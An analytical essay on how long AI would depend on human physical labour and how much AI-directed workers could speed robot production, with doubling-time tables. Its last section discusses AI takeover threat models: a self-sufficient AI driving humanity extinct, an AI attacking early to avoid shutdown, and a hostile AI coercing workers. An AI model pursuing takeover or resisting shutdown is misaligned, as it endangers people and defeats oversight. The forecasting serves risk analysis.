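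A 98% success rate means one failure in every 50 parts, or about one every half hour for each robot. In a workshop with 15 robots, one would fail about every two minutes, and a person would have to step in whenever a robot couldn't recover by itself. At 99.99%, each robot would fail about once every four days of continuous work. In this example, the robots have replaced most of a job, and clearing their failures takes little skill, but they still need someone nearby.

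The robots have also run for only about 1,000 hours. That appears to be their combined total, since 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each take roughly 600 to 700 hours. Each robot would then have worked for about 80 hours, or two working weeks, which is far too little to answer Lee's question about durability.

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has tested longer shifts. In March, one of its humanoids fastened nuts for three hours with a 90.2% success rate, and the company reported 98% in July. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) reports that in November, Xiaomi's humanoids sorted plastic side covers for eight hours and met the station's needs for the day. Xiaomi didn't publish how many parts they sorted, how often they failed or whether people helped. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică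 auto* notes that Xiaomi's video is sped up and not continuous, so outsiders can't check the claim. The video also shows a wheeled robot helping after a part fell.

Most other factory jobs for humanoids are equally simple. Ecns.cn's *Humanoid robots join the workforce at auto parts factory in Hangzhou* (2026) describes nearly 20 humanoids that load and unload a production line. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car factories for at least eight years.

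Other kinds of robots are doing more delicate work. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a Shanghai factory already uses robotic arms from Flexiv, which use cameras and force sensors to plug memory cards into servers. Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot separating two pieces of fabric will distort them if it grips too hard and lose them if it grips too gently.

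Specialized arms with force sensors are making progress without humanlike hands, as Binder would expect. But none of these examples involves installing equipment or repairing broken machines, the jobs an expanding robot industry would most need people for.

### Could AI skip this period?

Several readers of the Forethought note doubted that AI would need to direct people at all. One argued that capable robots might already be everywhere by the time AI could do all cognitive work. For example, Tesla's self-driving cars are held back by software, so a good enough AI could take over the existing fleet immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* similarly argues that millions of robots could already be at work if human-level AI arrived in 2036.

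The sooner AI can do all cognitive work, the longer it would probably depend on people for physical work, unless it also speeds up robot production a great deal. Shanghai's target is to have 8,000 humanoids on production lines by 2028. If AI could do all cognitive work by about 2030, there would probably be far too few capable robots to replace people.

Another reader asked why an AI would talk clumsy people through each task when it could take over an old factory and some drones. Existing machines could do more under AI control. Companies have installed millions of industrial arms, but setting one up for a new job can cost several times as much as the arm because engineers have to plan every movement. An AI system could do the planning and handle exceptions. Somebody would still have to unbolt the arm, move it and connect it to new equipment, so AI control would probably reduce the number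 of workers needed, but not to zero.

Cotra thinks AI could first become self-sufficient through tiny or partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, rather than through ordinary robots. A reader suggested growing large amounts of living material as fast as fruit flies multiply, then turning it into bigger working bodies, the way a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Lee thinks this technology could take decades to develop. As a comparison, he says airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

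Even in Cotra's version, the AI systems would start by directing people and robots in a laboratory. They would need fewer people, perhaps for a much shorter time. It's hard to say how much shorter, because some experiments have to wait for organisms to grow. A fruit fly, for example, takes about a week to develop from egg to adult.

### Why the period might last longer

People might keep doing physical work because they are cheaper than robots. Lee observes that a specialized machine can often do 90% of a task if a person puts a box of parts next to it, so the owner has little reason to buy a humanoid. By Cotra's definition, AI would remain dependent on people as long as such arrangements were common in essential industries, even if robots could do the work instead.

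Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology is ready. AI companies already automate their own research as aggressively as they can, and they could buy suppliers that moved too slowly. This argument seems right for chip design but less convincing for copper mines and electricity networks, which have strict safety rules and gain little by removing the last few workers.

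Workers might also refuse to take direction from an AI. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with a society in which an AI made all the important decisions and told them exactly what to do. But a job at a building company that uses an AI coach is much less extreme, and high wages would attract many people to it. Refusal would also have to be widespread to have much effect, because AI direction makes individual workers easier to replace.

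Governments could prolong either kind of dependence. Companies would need skilled people for longer if the monitoring of workers were restricted, and people who follow instructions for longer if robots were. Binder thinks rules would slow the change but not stop it, since production would move to whichever state or country allowed it and the others would fall behind. Even if that is true in the long run, a delay of several years in the leading countries would keep AI dependent on people there for that much longer.

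Unwritten know-how is harder to assess. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that smarter AI could learn the rest by trial and error. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder adds that office work also involves unwritten knowledge, so an AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at acquiring it. Once one copy of an AI had learned something, the other copies could use it too.

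AI-directed labor would help AI collect this knowledge, because every repair guided through a worker's camera would leave a record of what the worker did and whether it succeeded. Tesla already trains its humanoid on recordings from workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. The more work people did under AI direction, the sooner AI might be able to do without them. But a video doesn't show how hard a technician turned a valve or how a loose connector felt, so people would probably keep the jobs that depend on touch the longest.

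## How many years of dependence could AI direction remove?

A general web search found no published estimate of how many years of dependence on people AI could remove by directing human workers. The closest figures are two guesses about how much superintelligence could speed up production using every method available to it. Kokotajlo guesses that superintelligences could reach a billion humanoids a year in one year instead of five, which would save four years. The notes to *AI 2027* use the same factor of five for converting factories. Both guesses also include better robot designs and governments waiving regulations, so AI-directed labor would account for only part of the four years.

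Forethought expects the returns from AI-directed labor to arrive before millions of robots do, but it doesn't convert its tenfold gain into years. The figures below are illustrative conversions that don't come from any of the sources.

### The basic rule

Suppose yearly robot production doubles every D years. If AI direction multiplies production by m and leaves D unchanged, production reaches its target earlier by at most:

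years saved = D × log₂(m)

Here log₂(m) is the number of doublings in a factor of m. A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, so it saves 3.3 doubling times.

| One-time gain (m) | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3x | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 10x | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

The formula doesn't include the target, so a given gain saves the same time whether AI needs one million robots a year or 100 million, provided the target is at least m times present production. This helps because nobody knows how many robots AI would need.

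A given gain saves more time when growth is slow, so the estimate should use a doubling time that fits the period it covers. Production of robotic arms now doubles about every eight years, and at that rate a tenfold gain would save about 27 years. But growth is unlikely to be that slow once robots can do most manual jobs. Humanoid production currently doubles in roughly six to eight months, and Binder expects a fully automated economy to double about once a year, so the first two columns seem more relevant than the third.

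### One-time gains and faster growth

A higher growth rate shortens every doubling, so the time it saves depends on how far production still has to go. Going from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 10 million a year is a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, the wait changes as follows:

| Effect of AI direction | Doublings left | Length of each | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
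| None | 9.3 | 1 year | 9.3 years |
| 3.6-fold one-time gain | 7.4 | 1 year | 7.4 years |
| Tenfold one-time gain | 6.0 | 1 year | 6.0 years |
| Doubled growth rate | 9.3 | 6 months | 4.6 years |
| Tenfold gain and doubled growth rate | 6.0 | 6 months | 3.0 years |

The 3.6-fold gain is the central total from the earlier calculation that combined workers, firms and a larger workforce.

Doubling the growth rate saves more time than the tenfold gain in this example only because production starts so low. Production will probably be much higher by the time AI systems can direct a whole industry. Epoch expects about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, which is only 5.6 doublings short of 10 million. From that level, the tenfold gain would still save 3.3 years, while doubling the growth rate would save 2.8. In general, doubling the growth rate saves more time than an m-fold gain only if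 production has to rise by a factor of more than m², which is 100 for a tenfold gain.

AI direction might also raise the growth rate slightly, since faster construction would make each later round of factories arrive sooner. In the example that starts from 16,000, a growth rate only 25% higher would save 1.9 years, about as much as the 3.6-fold gain. Leaving small improvements in construction speed out of an estimate could therefore leave out half the effect.

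Real growth isn't steady, and a one-time gain saves the time that the last doublings before the target would have taken. In Binder's transition model from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, with a half-year construction delay and half of output saved, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If AI direction somehow doubled the output of power stations at the start without changing how it grew afterwards, output would reach four times today's level after 4.3 years instead of 6.6, saving the 2.3 years of the second doubling. Growth in humanoids seems to be slowing, so their last doublings could take the longest, and a gain could save more time than the first doubling time suggests.

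### Delays, factories and parts

The formula assumes that the gain arrives in time, but companies would need a while to equip and train their workers.

Such delays may not reduce the time saved. In the example above, a tenfold gain brings the target forward to year 6.0 whether it arrives in the first year or the fifth, because it multiplies whatever production is by then. A gain that arrives after year 6.0 saves less time. Delays matter more when growth is fast and the target is close. If production started at 200,000 and doubled every six months, it would reach 10 million in 2.8 years, or in 1.2 years with a tenfold gain. If companies needed two years to equip and train everyone, the saving would fall from 1.7 years to 0.8.

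Part of the gain would also come only after new factories are built. By the same reasoning, this delay reduces the saving only if the target is close.

Construction times reduce the benefit more when the gain is in the growth rate. Suppose production doubles every year, and construction and delivery that AI can't shorten take up half of that year. Doubling the speed of everything else would cut the doubling time to nine months, not six. The wait for 10 million humanoids a year would then be 7.0 years instead of 4.6, which halves the time saved.

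Parts shortages reduce the gain, because robot production can't exceed what the supply of the scarcest part allows. A tenfold increase from 16,000 humanoids a year would bring production to 160,000, well below the 500,000 that the current supply of reducer gears allows. But a tenfold increase from 200,000 would bring it to 2 million, which would require four times that supply.

AI direction would therefore have to work in the gear plants too. Even if robot assembly could go ten times as fast, tripling the output of those plants would save only 1.0 to 1.4 years at the growth rates that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for reducers after a demand shock.

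### When robots aren't good enough

AI can stop depending on people only when robots can do all the necessary work and there are enough of them. If robots still can't splice a cable or repair a pump, making ten times as many doesn't help. AI direction would produce enough robots sooner, but this shortens the dependence only if robots can do the work before there would have been enough of them without AI direction.

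The next table assumes that 10 million capable humanoids a year would be enough, and that production starts at 16,000 and doubles every year:

| Robots can do the necessary work from | End of dependence without AI direction | End with a tenfold gain | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 9.3 | Year 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Year 8 | Year 9.3 | Year 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 |

The middle row is a bit generous because it holds only if the robots built before year 8 need new software but not new bodies. If their hands weren't good enough, factories would have to start making a better model in year 8, and most of the earlier production would be wasted.

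If robots' ability is the limit, the training data from AI-directed labor could matter more than the extra robots, but there is no evidence from which to estimate its effect.

The most optimistic and the most skeptical forecasts both imply that AI direction could save little time, for opposite reasons. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder argues that making the robots is not the obstacle. He thinks making them at scale would take only a few years once people knew what to build, and that an AI able to do all remote work would probably supply that knowledge. The whole wait would then be so short that even a large speedup could remove at most a few years.

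Lee expects a long wait, mostly for a good enough prototype. He allows another 10 to 20 years for production to spread 100 million to a billion robots around the world. If production started from 1,000 robots and grew steadily, each tenfold increase would take roughly two to four years. A tenfold gain from AI direction would therefore save about two to four years out of a median forecast of 50.

### Which input matters most

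A baseline for comparison is a 3.6-fold gain with production that doubles every year, starts at 16,000 and has to reach 10 million. If robots are good enough in time, AI direction saves 1.8 years. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Range | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the one-time gain | 1.7x to 12x | 0.8 to 3.6 |
| Doubling time without AI direction | 6 months to 2 years | 0.9 to 3.7 |
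| Arrival of the gain | any time in the first 7 years | 1.8 |
| Robots good enough | by year 7, or only after year 9.3 | 1.8 or 0 |
| Additional rise in the growth rate | none to double | 1.8 to 5.6 |

Faster growth has the largest effect on the saving, and of these inputs, only robot ability can reduce it to nothing. The size of the one-time gain matters less, though it takes up most of the discussion of AI-directed labor. Going from the central total to the highest one more than triples output but adds only 1.7 years to the saving, because each doubling of the gain saves one more doubling time.

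If the number of robots is the limit, the most defensible estimate seems to be that AI direction would remove half a year to two years of dependence. This corresponds to a two- to fourfold gain in production while production doubles every 6 to 12 months. Removing over three years would require either a tenfold gain throughout the supply chain or a lasting rise in the growth rate. If robot ability is the limit, the extra production would not shorten the period of dependence.

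### How soon a misaligned AI could do without people

In her debate with Lee, Cotra says that AI seems to need to be self-sufficient to drive humanity completely extinct. By her reasoning, shortening AI's dependence on humans by half a year to two years would bring forward the earliest date at which it could do this by the same amount.

Cotra's forecasts imply very roughly five years in which AI outperforms human researchers but still needs people for physical work. If AI direction shortened that period by half a year to two years, it would remove 10% to 40% of it. If Lee is right that the dependence will last for decades, the same reduction would hardly matter.

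A reader of the Forethought note thought its estimates implied a pace two to four times slower than *AI 2027*. In that scenario, people realize they are obsolete in late 2029, about two years after the AI becomes superintelligent. At the slower pace, that gap would be four to eight years, and one or two years would be a substantial part of it.

Reaching self-sufficiency earlier would not necessarily bring a takeover forward by the same amount. The AI in *AI 2027* waits unusually long to attack humanity because its chance of success improves as it gathers power and it cares more about reliability than speed. It attacks in mid-2030, when the remaining people impede its expansion. An AI that faced a rival, or expected its developers to shut it down, would have more reason to act as soon as it could.

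A hostile AI might also act before it was self-sufficient, if it could persuade or force people to keep working. AI direction would then matter much more than the years-saved formula implies, because the AI would need only unskilled workers. On Lee's timeline, AI direction could remove a decade of dependence on experts but only a few years of dependence on manual labor.

A deadline based on today's growth could come too late for a government that wanted to act before AI became self-sufficient. If robot production had been doubling every year, a tenfold gain would add more than three years' worth of ordinary growth in a short time. A limit based on the number of capable robots would adjust automatically, but it would require counting them. Governments could also make up the lost time by slowing later growth. In the baseline case, a 3.6-fold gain leaves 7.4 doublings to go, and lengthening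 each of them from 12 months to 15 would cancel out the time saved.
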